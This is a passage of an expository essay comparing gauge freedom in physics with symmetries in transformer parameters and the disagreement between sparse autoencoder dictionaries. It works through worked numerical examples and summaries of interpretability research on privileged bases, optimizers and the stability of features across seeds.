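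Weatherall argues that many gauge theories have no excess structure. One can also formulate electromagnetism on a fibre bundle, which attaches a circle of possible phases to each point of spacetime and includes a rule for comparing the phases at neighbouring points. This formulation treats descriptions related by a gauge transformation as equivalent from the start. Weatherall originally claimed to have proved it equivalent to the formulation based on fields. He later found an error and withdrew that claim, but the conclusion that the bundle formulation has no excess structure survives. *On (Some) Gauge Theories of Gravity* (2025) does find excess structure in two reformulations of general relativity by the same criterion.

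Rovelli (2013), in *Why Gauge?*, argues that gauge variables matter when one system interacts with another. He imagines a fleet of spaceships in empty space, arranged in a line, so a single number gives each ship's position. The ships can measure only the distances between them, so shifting them all by the same amount changes nothing they can measure. Three ships have two independent distances. A second fleet of two ships, with one distance between them, then arrives.

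The five ships together have four independent distances, but the separate fleets account for only three. The missing one is the gap between the fleets:

c = y₁ − x₃

where x₃ is the position of the last ship in the first fleet and y₁ is the position of the first alien ship. Neither position meant anything while its fleet was alone, but their difference is measurable. In general, fleets of N and M ships have N + M − 2 distances when considered separately and N + M − 1 when considered together. Rovelli calls gauge variables "handles" through which systems couple. In electromagnetism, the term that links the field to electrons contains the potential A, not the fields E and B.

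Rovelli (2020), in *Gauge is more than mathematical redundancy*, adds the example of a black hole, whose position would have no meaning in a universe that contained nothing else. Real black holes have positions relative to other objects, such as their host galaxies. *The Meaning and Facets of `Symmetry' in Physics* (2026) likewise finds that coupling two systems generally requires more than the internal relations of each.

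Rovelli and Weatherall disagree less than this suggests. The gap between the fleets is an invariant of the combined system, and Rovelli accepts that one can always enlarge the system in this way. He warns that reducing each part to its own invariants before combining them loses information. Weatherall asks whether a formulation makes distinctions that correspond to nothing in the system it describes. It can be wrong to count two shifted copies of an isolated fleet as different situations, and also wrong to discard the fleet's positions before another fleet arrives.

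Nguyen and colleagues argue that surplus structure is needed to represent fields region by region. The coil in Aharonov and Bohm's experiment illustrates why. We can divide the space around it into two halves that overlap slightly at both ends. Within each half, a gauge transformation can reduce the potential to zero, so each looks like a region around a coil without a current. But if the two transformations match in one overlap, they differ in the other by an amount equal to the magnetic flux. Keeping only the invariants of each half loses this information.

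*On Representational Redundancy, Surplus Structure, and the Hole Argument* (2019) replies that "surplus" has two meanings in this debate. Weatherall's surplus is the distinctions between potentials that represent the same field. Nguyen and colleagues defend the gauge transformations, which remain even after one declares those potentials equivalent. Physicists can need the transformations to join regions together without needing the distinctions.

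### What gauge freedom permits

Physicists can use whichever axes or gauge suit the problem, as long as their claims about the world concern only invariants. The Coulomb potential on Earth changes instantly because of the choice of gauge, but the eight-minute delay of the fields is physical. The invariants include relations between systems, such as the gap between the fleets and the angle between the neutrino's two bases.

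Coordinates and gauges are a secure precedent for using several descriptions, but they don't support the first premise of the argument from precedent, because the descriptions are consistent with each other. If the decompositions of a neural network are like gauges, we also have to give up treating anything that differs between them, such as the number of parts in a vector, as a fact about the network.

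## Changes of basis inside a transformer

Many different settings of a transformer's parameters compute exactly the same function, and a fixed rule converts one such setting into another. They therefore pass the test for redescription, as the Coulomb and Lorenz gauges do. For this reason, van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, applies the physicists' term to transformers. François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, also borrow from gauge theory, but they don't claim that transformers have gauge symmetries in the full sense of field theory. In physics, a gauge transformation can vary from one point of spacetime to the next, whereas some of the changes below must be the same throughout the network.

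### Rotating the residual stream

Suppose we rotate every vector in the residual stream, so that h becomes Rh for some rotation matrix R. We can compensate by changing every matrix that touches the stream. A matrix W that reads from the stream becomes WRᵀ, where Rᵀ is the transpose of R and undoes the rotation. A matrix that writes to the stream becomes RW. Then

reading: (WRᵀ)(Rh) = Wh

writing: (RW)a = R(Wa)

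where a is whatever the layer has computed. Each layer therefore works with the same numbers as before, and what it adds to the stream is rotated in the same way as the stream itself. The table of starting vectors for tokens changes like a writing matrix, and the final matrix that produces the predictions changes like a reading matrix.

All layers have to use the same rotation R, because each layer adds its output to the vector already in the stream, and the sum is only correct if both vectors use the same axes. Van Nierop shows that every layer could have its own rotation if we inserted an extra rotation matrix into the path that carries the old vector past the layer. In this view, the designers of an ordinary transformer have already fixed part of the gauge by leaving this matrix out.

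In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) multiplied a random rotation into all the matrices of a trained model with 200 million parameters and measured its loss again. The loss stayed at about 3.02, and the change was much smaller than the difference between models trained from different seeds.

### Full rotations or signed permutations

Publications differ about which rotations a transformer permits. The reason is the normalisation step that comes before each layer. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by its own learned gain:

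RMSNorm(h)ᵢ = γᵢhᵢ / √(mean of the squared entries)

A rotation doesn't affect the denominator, since it preserves the vector's length. But each gain multiplies the coordinate along a particular axis, so the result depends on the choice of axes. Ignoring the denominator, gains of 2 and 1 turn the vector (3, 4) into (6, 4). In axes that lie along and across the vector, its coordinates are (5, 0), and the same gains turn them into (10, 0). Converted back to the original axes, this is (6, 8) rather than (6, 4).

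A matrix multiplication always follows normalisation, so engineers can avoid the problem by multiplying the gains into that matrix and then setting them all to one. The network then permits every rotation. SliceGPT and QuaRot, two methods for reducing the computation and memory that language models need, rely on this.

If we instead keep the gains where they are, we can only reorder the coordinates and flip the signs of some of them. Sweeney (2026) proves this in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*. A stream with d coordinates has 2^d × d! of these signed permutations, or eight when d is 2. The proof assumes that no two coordinates have the same gains in every layer. If two did, we could rotate them into each other, just as equal masses would make the neutrino's mass basis arbitrary. Sweeney checked five public models and found up to 345 coordinates with tied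 gains in individual layers, but no pair that was tied in every layer.

Older models often use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean. Flipping only some of the signs changes the mean, so a network with LayerNorm permits reordering the entries and flipping all their signs at once, but no other sign changes. When Sweeney flipped signs at random in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, the model's scores for the next token changed by as much as 105.8. Permitted changes in seven other models altered the scores by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error. If we absorb LayerNorm's gains as well, the permitted rotations are those that leave the vector (1, 1, …, 1) unchanged, the group van Nierop describes.

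These accounts are compatible, though they differ about whether a network with absorbed gains still has the same architecture. The answer depends on the task. The distinction doesn't matter for calculating outputs, but it does for moving a list of important coordinates from one copy of a network to another, because a general rotation spreads each coordinate over all the others.

### Queries and keys

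The attention part of a layer consists of several heads, each of which decides how much information to move between positions in the text. From the vector x at one position, a head computes a query q = W_Q x. From the vector y at another position, it computes a key k = W_K y. The attention score is the product

q · k = q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ + …

A higher score means that the first position takes more information from the second.

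Here is a head in two dimensions. Let

W_Q = [1 0; 0 2] and W_K = [3 0; 0 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. For x = y = (1, 1), the query is (1, 2), the key is (3, 1), and the score is 3 + 2 = 5. Now add the second coordinate of every query to its first coordinate, and subtract the first coordinate of every key from its second:

| | Original head | Changed head |
|---|---|---|
| W_Q | [1 0; 0 2] | [1 2; 0 2] |
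| W_K | [3 0; 0 1] | [3 0; −3 1] |
| Query | (1, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Key | (3, 1) | (3, −2) |
| Angle between query and key | 45° | 67° |
| Attention score | 5 | 9 − 4 = 5 |

A change of basis preserves the attention score but can change the lengths of the query and key and the angle between them. So a researcher who finds that a query and a key point in similar directions has learned something about the chosen coordinates as well as about the network.

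The two heads give the same score for every input because the score depends on the matrices only through the product W_QᵀW_K. This product is [3 0; 0 2] in both heads, so the score is always 3x₁y₁ + 2x₂y₂. More generally, we can multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix S without changing the score, as long as we multiply W_K by the transpose of S⁻¹. François and Ravera allow only rotations because they multiply both matrices by the same S, and then only a rotation preserves the score.

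Before computing the score, many current models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position in the text. This method, called rotary position embedding, rules out most of these changes. Suppose that, for some pair of positions, it turns the key a quarter-turn clockwise relative to the query. The original head's key becomes (1, −3), giving a score of −5, while the changed head's key becomes (−2, −3), giving a score of −12. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) points out that simple rescaling, such as doubling all the queries and halving all the keys, still preserves the score.

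We can also change the basis of a head's values. The head computes a value W_V y at each position, averages the values with weights that depend on the scores, and writes the result to the residual stream through a matrix W_O. Its output depends on W_V and W_O only through the product W_O W_V, so we can replace W_V with S⁻¹W_V and W_O with W_O S for any invertible S. Unlike the rotation of the residual stream, these changes can be different for every head.

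Van Nierop counts the independent directions of change this gives. GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and the queries, keys and values each have 64 dimensions. The heads contribute 2 × 12 × 12 × 64² = 1,179,648 directions and the shared rotation contributes 293,761. The total is about 1.3% of the model's 117 million parameters.

### Neurons

Each neuron in an MLP has incoming weights, which determine its input z, and outgoing weights, which determine what it adds to the residual stream. Swapping two neurons along with all their weights doesn't change the MLP's output, so the numbering of neurons is arbitrary.

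Whether one can also rescale a neuron depends on its nonlinear function. ReLU sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive inputs unchanged. If we double a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones, an input of 3 becomes 6, and halving 6 gives 3 again, so the result is the same. The same change would alter the result with GELU, a smoother function, because GELU(1) is 0.84 but half of GELU(2) is 0.98. Many recent models use gated neurons, which multiply the output of such a function by a second, linear input. One can rescale that linear input whatever the function is.

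Applying any of these functions in rotated neuron axes generally gives a different result. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45°, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). We can still describe an MLP in rotated axes, but the nonlinear function then no longer acts on one coordinate at a time. In this respect, the network is more like the neutrino than the arrow, because part of its operation picks out a basis.

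### Claims that depend on coordinates

Sweeney applies the physicists' rule about invariants to interpretability research by relabelling a model's coordinates in a permitted way, repeating the analysis, and checking whether the findings still hold. One common analysis ranks the residual stream's coordinates by their influence on the output. In four models, the top ten coordinates before and after relabelling had no index numbers in common, but all ten matched once Sweeney converted the numbers back.

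The conversion has to be complete. Sweeney trained a small add-on that lets the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B classify the sentiment of sentences with 94.5% accuracy, then moved it to a relabelled copy of the model. Accuracy was 94.4% with the full conversion, but only 52.3%, about the same as without the add-on, when the coordinates were put in the right order without the sign changes.

Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, uses a related freedom to decide what to measure. For any choice of one positive factor per layer, there is a network that computes the same function with each layer's residual vectors scaled by that layer's factor. Mazaheri uses a matrix that approximates how a change in one layer's vector affects the final layer's. The size of this matrix depends on the factors, so Mazaheri draws no conclusions from its size. Mazaheri takes the measurements after the model's final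 normalisation, which cancels the factors.

### Sparse dictionaries under a change of basis

A change of basis affects an SAE in a predictable way. Suppose we rotate the activation vectors, so that x becomes Rx, and change the SAE to match:

W_enc → W_enc Rᵀ

W_dec → R W_dec

b_dec → R b_dec

The code doesn't change, because z = f(W_enc RᵀRx + b_enc) = f(W_enc x + b_enc). The reconstruction becomes Rx', and since a rotation preserves lengths, ‖Rx − Rx'‖ = ‖x − x'‖. Both terms of the loss therefore stay the same. Sweeney proves this for the changes of basis permitted when the network's gains are in place, but the proof uses only the fact that these changes preserve lengths, so it also covers any rotation once the gains are absorbed.

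For example, a dictionary with the direction (0.6, 0.8) can reconstruct the vector (3, 4) exactly with a coefficient of 5. In the turned axes, the vector is (5, 0), the direction is (1, 0), and the coefficient is still 5. Turning the axes can change the number of non-zero coordinates, but it doesn't change the number of active latents as long as the dictionary turns with the data.

Rotating the dictionary but not the data produces a different dictionary, rather than the same one in another notation. In this example the new dictionary is worse, because the direction (1, 0) can reconstruct (3, 4) only as (3, 0), with a squared error of 16.

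Two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same network, in the same coordinates, therefore don't differ by a gauge transformation. Only the order of their latents is arbitrary, since Sweeney also shows that reordering an SAE's latents leaves its loss unchanged. Suppose we match up the latents as well as possible and find that a direction in one dictionary is 40° from its nearest counterpart in the other. Rotating the network and both dictionaries together doesn't change that angle, the two reconstruction errors, or the numbers of active latents.

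The two dictionaries could still be redescriptions of each other for some other reason, but showing this would require an exact rule that converts the codes of one into the codes of the other. The freedom to choose a basis doesn't provide that rule. So the gauge precedent can justify describing a residual stream in any axes, but not keeping two dictionaries that disagree.

Separately trained networks that do similar things needn't be the same network in different coordinates. Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B have residual streams of the same size, and Sweeney tried to convert the activations of one into those of the other. On new text, the best signed permutation did worse than always predicting the average activation. The best rotation did better, but explained only about 15% of the variance.

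### Equivalent networks that train differently

The symmetries so far concern what a finished network computes. Training can tell equivalent networks apart.

An optimizer is the rule that adjusts the parameters during training. Gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient, which measures how strongly the loss depends on that parameter. Adam, a popular alternative, also divides each change by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients, so all parameters move at similar speeds.

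Kim gives an example with two parameters, a and b, whose product is the network's output. The loss is (ab)²/2, so training should push the product towards zero. One copy of the network starts at (1, 1) and another at (10, 0.1), and both output 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, Adam's first step lowers every parameter by 0.01:

first copy: 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801

second copy: 9.99 × 0.09 = 0.8991

The copies no longer compute the same function. To stay equivalent to the first copy, the second would have had to lower a by 0.1 and b by 0.001.

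Kim proves that none of the standard optimizers, including gradient descent, AdamW (a variant of Adam) and Lion, keeps such copies equivalent if the copies share a learning rate. When a matrix becomes c times larger, its gradients become c times smaller, but its updates would need to become c times larger. Standard optimizers make smaller or same-sized updates when gradients shrink. The proof does not rule out unusual optimizers, such as one that adjusts both matrices of a pair together.

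The effect can be large. Kim trained a language model with 124 million parameters for 10,000 steps, made a copy, and rescaled pairs of matrices in the copy by factors that grew with depth. This changed the validation loss by less than 0.0001. Kim then trained both versions for another 5,000 steps with a fresh optimizer. Averaged over seven seeds, the original reached a perplexity of 20.84 and the rescaled copy 24.62. (Lower perplexity means the model predicts text better.) When Kim rebalanced the pairs at the restart and regularly afterwards, the copies finished within 0.02 of the original.

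Gradient descent treats rotated copies of a network alike because the gradient rotates with the parameters, but Adam doesn't, because it normalises each parameter separately. Sweeney shows by calculation that even AdamW, the usual optimizer, treats copies alike if they differ only in the order and signs of their coordinates, provided that its stored averages change along with the parameters. These are also the symmetries that survive with the gains in place.

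### Favoured axes in trained models

In 2023, Elhage and colleagues found that the entries of a transformer's residual stream activation vectors don't follow a bell curve. In a typical layer of their model, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. If the axes of the residual stream were arbitrary, one would expect the network's features to point in random directions relative to them, and the entries should then roughly follow a bell curve. Elhage and colleagues also measured kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher if extreme values are common. It was far above 3 in the original axes and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

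To find the cause, Elhage and colleagues replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all axes alike, but the extreme values remained. They also trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers, to test whether the limited precision of computer arithmetic was responsible. The model learned just as well as the original. The stream now had a kurtosis of about 3, but the extreme values reappeared in the axes that the layers used. When every layer had its own rotation, the extreme values nearly vanished. Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed them to the Adam optimizer, which adjusts each stored weight separately and so favours the axes in which the weights are stored.

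Later work mostly supports this. In 2024, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reported that a model with 12 million parameters had no favoured axes when it was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam. *S2D* (2026) reviews further evidence, including a finding that the extreme values shrink when Adam adapts less to individual coordinates. But Adam can't be the whole explanation. According to *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026), networks use extreme values to rescale their other activations, and architectures that provide another way to do this have much smaller activations even when trained with Adam. Perhaps the architecture makes large values useful, and Adam determines which axes they fall on.

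The favoured axes also carry some information about language. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared 12 language models using 627 sentences. They paired each coordinate of one model with the most similar coordinate of another and measured their correlation on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 in the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but the original axes had the higher correlation in all 12 comparisons. They were also better at predicting brain activity in people who read the sentences, with a correlation of 0.065 instead of 0.054 in one experiment and 0.071 instead of 0.052 in another. But an optimized rotation did considerably better than the original axes, so de Varda and colleagues call the original axes only partially canonical.

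### Function and training

A defender of the gauge analogy can reply that all this concerns how engineers train and run networks and doesn't change the function a network computes. For example, the rotated model of Elhage and colleagues made the same predictions even though it no longer had favoured axes.

The same reply works for hardware. To save memory, engineers often round a network's numbers to a few allowed values. If these are the sixteen whole numbers from −8 to 7, they can represent an extreme value of 7, but any entry between −0.5 and 0.5 becomes zero. A rotation spreads the extreme value over many coordinates, so the allowed values can be closer together and rounding causes less error. Two networks that are equivalent in exact arithmetic can therefore perform differently on a real chip. Physicists who simulate fields on a computer may likewise find that one gauge produces smaller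 rounding errors than another, but they don't conclude that that gauge is physically special.

The reply is correct for questions about what a trained network computes, but not for questions about how the network acquired its structure or how it will respond to more training, because the optimizer is then part of the system under study. The optimizer is like the second fleet of spaceships in Rovelli's example. The direction of a network's axes doesn't affect the function it computes, but the angle between its features and Adam's axes does affect training. Rotating Adam's axes together with the network wouldn't change training.

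The choice of optimizer also determines which axes matter. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) shows that several newer optimizers, including SOAP and Muon, can be understood as taking their steps in a rotated coordinate system derived from the gradients. The paper's own method chooses the rotation differently and needed roughly a quarter fewer training steps than AdamW to reach the same loss. So the axes in which a network's weights are stored aren't the best ones for training it. These axes leave a measurable trace in networks trained with Adam, but they are a poor candidate for the network's one true basis.

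## How sparse dictionaries of one network disagree

Two dictionaries for the same activation vectors can differ even if the network's axes stay the same. Four simple inputs are enough to show one way this can happen.

### Four coloured shapes

A smaller version of Smith's network for coloured shapes would receive one shape at a time, either red or blue and either a circle or a square. Its activation vector would be r + c for a red circle, b + s for a blue square and so on, where r, b, c and s are perpendicular unit vectors.

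A "separate" dictionary has one latent for each colour and one for each shape, so each input activates two latents. A "combined" dictionary has one latent for each of the four colour-shape combinations, so each input activates only one.

| Input | Separate code (red, blue, circle, square) | Combined code (red circle, red square, blue circle, blue square) |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
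| Red square | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Blue circle | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Blue square | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

Both dictionaries have four latents, and both rebuild all four vectors exactly. As in Smith's example, a sparsity penalty favours the combined dictionary. The separate one needs coefficients that add up to 2, while the combined one needs a single coefficient of 1.41 if we scale its directions to length one. (The table leaves them at their natural length, so the coefficient is 1.)

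We can calculate the separate code from the combined one with sums:

red = red circle + red square

circle = red circle + blue circle

and likewise for blue and square. The reverse requires products:

red circle = red × circle

No weighted sum of the separate code, with or without a constant, equals the red-circle latent. Any such sum has the same total over a red circle and a blue square as over a red square and a blue circle, because each pair contains both colours and both shapes once. But the red-circle latent has a total of 1 over the first pair and 0 over the second. Since a change of basis always converts coordinates by weighted sums, the two dictionaries don't differ by a change of basis.

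The two dictionaries are redescriptions of each other on these four inputs, because the products convert one code into the other without loss, but they aren't interchangeable on a wider range of inputs. Suppose the network also receives a pale red circle, with the vector 0.5r + c. The separate dictionary rebuilds it exactly with the code (0.5, 0, 1, 0). The combined dictionary can't rebuild it, because each of its directions contains equal amounts of colour and shape, and so does any weighted sum of them, while the pale red circle contains only half as much colour as shape. Since an SAE's coefficients can't be negative, the closest it can get with this dictionary is two thirds of a red circle plus one sixth of a blue one.

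### When dictionaries contradict each other

A dictionary is a list of directions, so contradictions can arise only between claims about the network, not between the dictionaries themselves. Researchers make these claims with very different strengths.

The most modest claim about a dictionary is that it can reconstruct a given set of vectors with a given error and number of active latents. Such claims about different dictionaries can all be true, just as 3 × 4 and 2 × 6 both equal 12.

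A researcher can also claim that changing a latent has a certain effect on the output. For example, adding b − r to the vector for a red circle might make the network treat the circle as blue. Both dictionaries can express this intervention, as the blue direction minus the red one in the separate dictionary and as the blue-circle direction minus the red-circle one in the combined dictionary.

One person might claim that colours and shapes are the units the network computes with, and another that the four combinations are. These claims contradict each other only if both people mean the same step and each claims to have found its only units. They may mean different steps. For example, a neuron in the next layer that computes ReLU(blue + square − 1) responds only to blue squares, although colour and shape are still separate in its input. The first person could be right about the input and the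 second about the neuron.

For strict incompatibility, these contradictory claims would also have to be essential to the dictionaries' successes.

### Dictionaries from different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their seeds. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize the average similarity within pairs, once using the dictionary directions and once using the corresponding encoder weights. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46°).

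Two SAEs trained on the small language model Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 latents, shared 42% of them. In the much larger Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30%. Training more SAEs slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some of the unshared latents are easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description is a good predictor of when it is active. Its partner in the other SAE, with a similarity of about 0.1, responds to short groups of characters inside longer words. The other SAE may simply have no latent for such citations, so the mismatch doesn't show that the citation latent is mistaken.

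Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They report an average similarity of 0.80 between paired directions for TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest coefficients. But a high average can include many poor matches. If 60% of the pairs had a similarity of 0.97 and the other 40% had 0.55, the average would be 0.80, and 40% of the latents would fail Paulo and Belrose's test.

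Two SAEs can learn similar directions and still activate different latents on the same input. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active at a time. The average similarity of paired directions was 0.81, but the paper's measure of overlap implies that two SAEs shared only about 23 of their 40 active latents on a typical input.

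The latents also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE, 2% of the latents closely matched the reference after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. The SAE trained on 5 million tokens still reconstructed the activation vectors almost as well as the reference, and came close to it on a test of whether a single latent can identify a given concept. On several other tests, such as how well a language model can describe the latents, more data didn't consistently help.

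SAEs with few latents in common can therefore do about equally well on standard tests. This counts against strict incompatibility, because success that two SAEs share can't depend on latents that only one of them has.

### Unstable directions in a shared subspace

With only two SAEs, one can't tell whether an unmatched latent is a rare accident or something that most runs miss. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active at a time. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. They also compared other types of SAE on the same layer:

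| Type of SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (sparsity penalty) | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

Standard SAEs are the most reproducible but reconstruct the vectors least well. Paulo and Belrose also found standard SAEs more stable than TopK ones. Song and colleagues found the opposite with artificial data generated from a known dictionary of 16 directions in eight dimensions. The TopK SAE's directions had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, compared with 0.63 for the standard SAE. But Song and colleagues gave the TopK SAE an advantage by setting k to three, the true number of active directions. Nobody knows the right number for GPT-2, or whether there is one.

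The unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction. They are active less than half as often as the stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues compared removing some stable latents with removing four times as many unstable ones. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions. Descriptions of unstable latents tend to mention surface details such as capital letters or parts of words, while stable latents more often respond to phrases or broader meanings.

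The unstable directions from different seeds tend to lie in the same subspace, even though the individual directions differ. In the same way, two perpendicular directions in a plane span the same plane as another perpendicular pair turned by 30°, although none of the four directions coincide. A subspace calculated from one SAE's unstable latents closely fits those of the others. Much of this fit would be expected by chance, because the subspace has an effective dimension of about 60% of the full space, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of a typical vector's squared length. Gerasimov and colleagues found better evidence by training a classifier to recognise one SAE's unstable latents from their directions alone. It worked almost equally well on other SAEs.

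Gerasimov and colleagues then tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 true directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty directions were spread throughout the space, and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but latents for the crowded plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs. Since the SAEs disagreed even though the data had a true dictionary, disagreement between seeds doesn't show that a network has no true features. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't prove that every unstable latent in GPT-2 arises this way.

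They also built new SAEs from the latents that had reappeared most reliably across runs. After brief further training, these explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, so unstable directions are mostly unnecessary. But some latents became less reproducible during this training, so unstable directions may have some use.

Disagreement between SAEs trained from different seeds is therefore closest to a conflict in idealizations. An SAE has to use some set of directions in the shared subspace, but its success hardly depends on which ones. The conflict would be only a redescription if an exact rule converted one SAE's code into another's and left the subspace unchanged. The experiments on GPT-2 don't establish that such a rule exists, because they compare directions and subspaces rather than codes.

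Some of what SAEs find is reproducible. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random parameters, almost none of the latents were stable, although many of the others still received convincing descriptions. The stable latents in the real GPT-2 must therefore reflect something it learned.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

A larger dictionary might contain information that a smaller one lacks, or it might divide up the same information differently. Leask and colleagues distinguished these cases by "stitching" latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the new latent adds information the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the new latent duplicates information already in the smaller SAE and should replace an old latent.

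Since testing every combination would take too long, they classified latents by their similarity to the nearest direction in the smaller SAE, with a threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2. In an SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no counterpart this close in an SAE with 768. One of them activates on the phrase "make sure", and its similarity to the nearest directions in the smaller SAE is only about 0.3. When this latent is active, the smaller SAE's squared error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the increase in the larger SAE.

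Such latents show that the smaller dictionary is incomplete, but they don't contradict it, because someone can use the smaller dictionary without claiming that GPT-2 has no representation of "make sure".

Leask and colleagues found that some latents with counterparts in a smaller SAE resemble several of its latents at once, as a blue-square latent resembles both blue and square. To break down such latents, they trained a "meta-SAE" on the directions of another SAE. It described 49,152 directions with 2,304 meta-latents, using about four per direction on average. For example, a latent for Albert Einstein broke down into several meta-latents, including ones for scientists, famous people, Germany and words that begin with a capital E.

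The meta-latents closely resemble the latents of a smaller SAE, with 3,072 latents, that Leask and colleagues trained directly on GPT-2. This suggests that the larger dictionary partly consists of combinations of latents from the smaller one. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

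This translation is far from exact, because the meta-latents explain only 55% of the variance in the larger SAE's directions. Dictionaries of different sizes are therefore not restatements of each other. If reconstruction is the only measure of success, they aren't strictly incompatible either, because the larger dictionary matches the smaller one and improves on it. Between the smallest and the largest of the eight SAEs for GPT-2, the squared error falls from 2.72 to 1.14, while the average number of active latents rises only from 35 to 44.

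The case for keeping both depends on other tasks. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't show which size suits a given task, but a small dictionary might well be better for some. If someone wants to remove all information about colour, a single latent for blue is more convenient than separate latents for blue circles and blue squares. This is a reason to choose one dictionary over another even if they don't contradict each other.

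### Conditions for a unique dictionary

Two SAEs provably agree under some conditions. Song and colleagues rely on a theorem about the "spark condition". A dictionary satisfies this condition for a given k if two different codes with at most k active latents never produce the same vector. By the theorem, two dictionaries of the same size are identical, apart from the order and scale of their directions, if both satisfy the condition and both exactly reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of vectors using at most k active latents per vector.

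The theorem guarantees this for a suitable set of

k × C(m, k)²

vectors, where m is the number of latents and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For the artificial data with 16 directions, of which three are active, that is 940,800 vectors. Song and colleagues obtained nearly perfect agreement with 50,000, so far fewer can be enough. For an SAE with 4,096 latents, of which 40 are active, the number has 195 digits. The guarantee also requires exact reconstruction, which SAEs for language models don't achieve.

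The coloured shapes reveal another limitation. The theorem applies only after someone has chosen k. If k is 1, the combined dictionary can rebuild the four vectors and the separate one can't. If k is 2, the separate dictionary satisfies the spark condition and the combined one doesn't, because

red circle + blue square = red square + blue circle

A researcher who sets k has therefore already done much to decide which dictionary counts as correct.

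This equation also means that one dictionary can give two codes for the same vector. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, every continuous encoder can be matched in accuracy by another encoder that activates different latents on some inputs. They therefore call an SAE identifiable only if separate training runs give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, apart from the order and signs of the latents.

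They show that this holds, at least approximately, under several conditions. One is that latents which are active for the same input, or for any two inputs taken together, have directions that are almost perpendicular. More precisely, every code z that uses only such latents must satisfy

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

where D is the matrix of directions and δ is a small number. The combined dictionary would violate this condition if its latents could occur in pairs. The code (1, −1, −1, 1) has a squared length of 4, but its directions add up to zero.

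The reconstruction error must also be small, the latents must occur in enough different combinations, and their coefficients must vary enough. The four coloured shapes fail this last condition because each latent, when present, always has the same coefficient. The pale red circle, whose colour has a different strength, distinguished the two dictionaries.

Nelson and colleagues modified the TopK SAE to bring it closer to these conditions. They allowed negative coefficients, penalised overlap between directions that occur together, and used an encoder that refines its code in several steps. The table compares SAEs trained from different seeds. The last column gives the number of latents active in both codes as a share of those active in either.

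| Data and type of SAE | Squared error | Average similarity of directions | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, TopK | 0.447 | 0.61 | 11% |
| Artificial, all three changes | 0.001 | 0.999 | 99.7% |
| Pythia-160M, TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 40% |
| Pythia-160M, negative coefficients only | 0.177 | 0.87 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M, all three changes | 0.148 | 0.80 | 38% |

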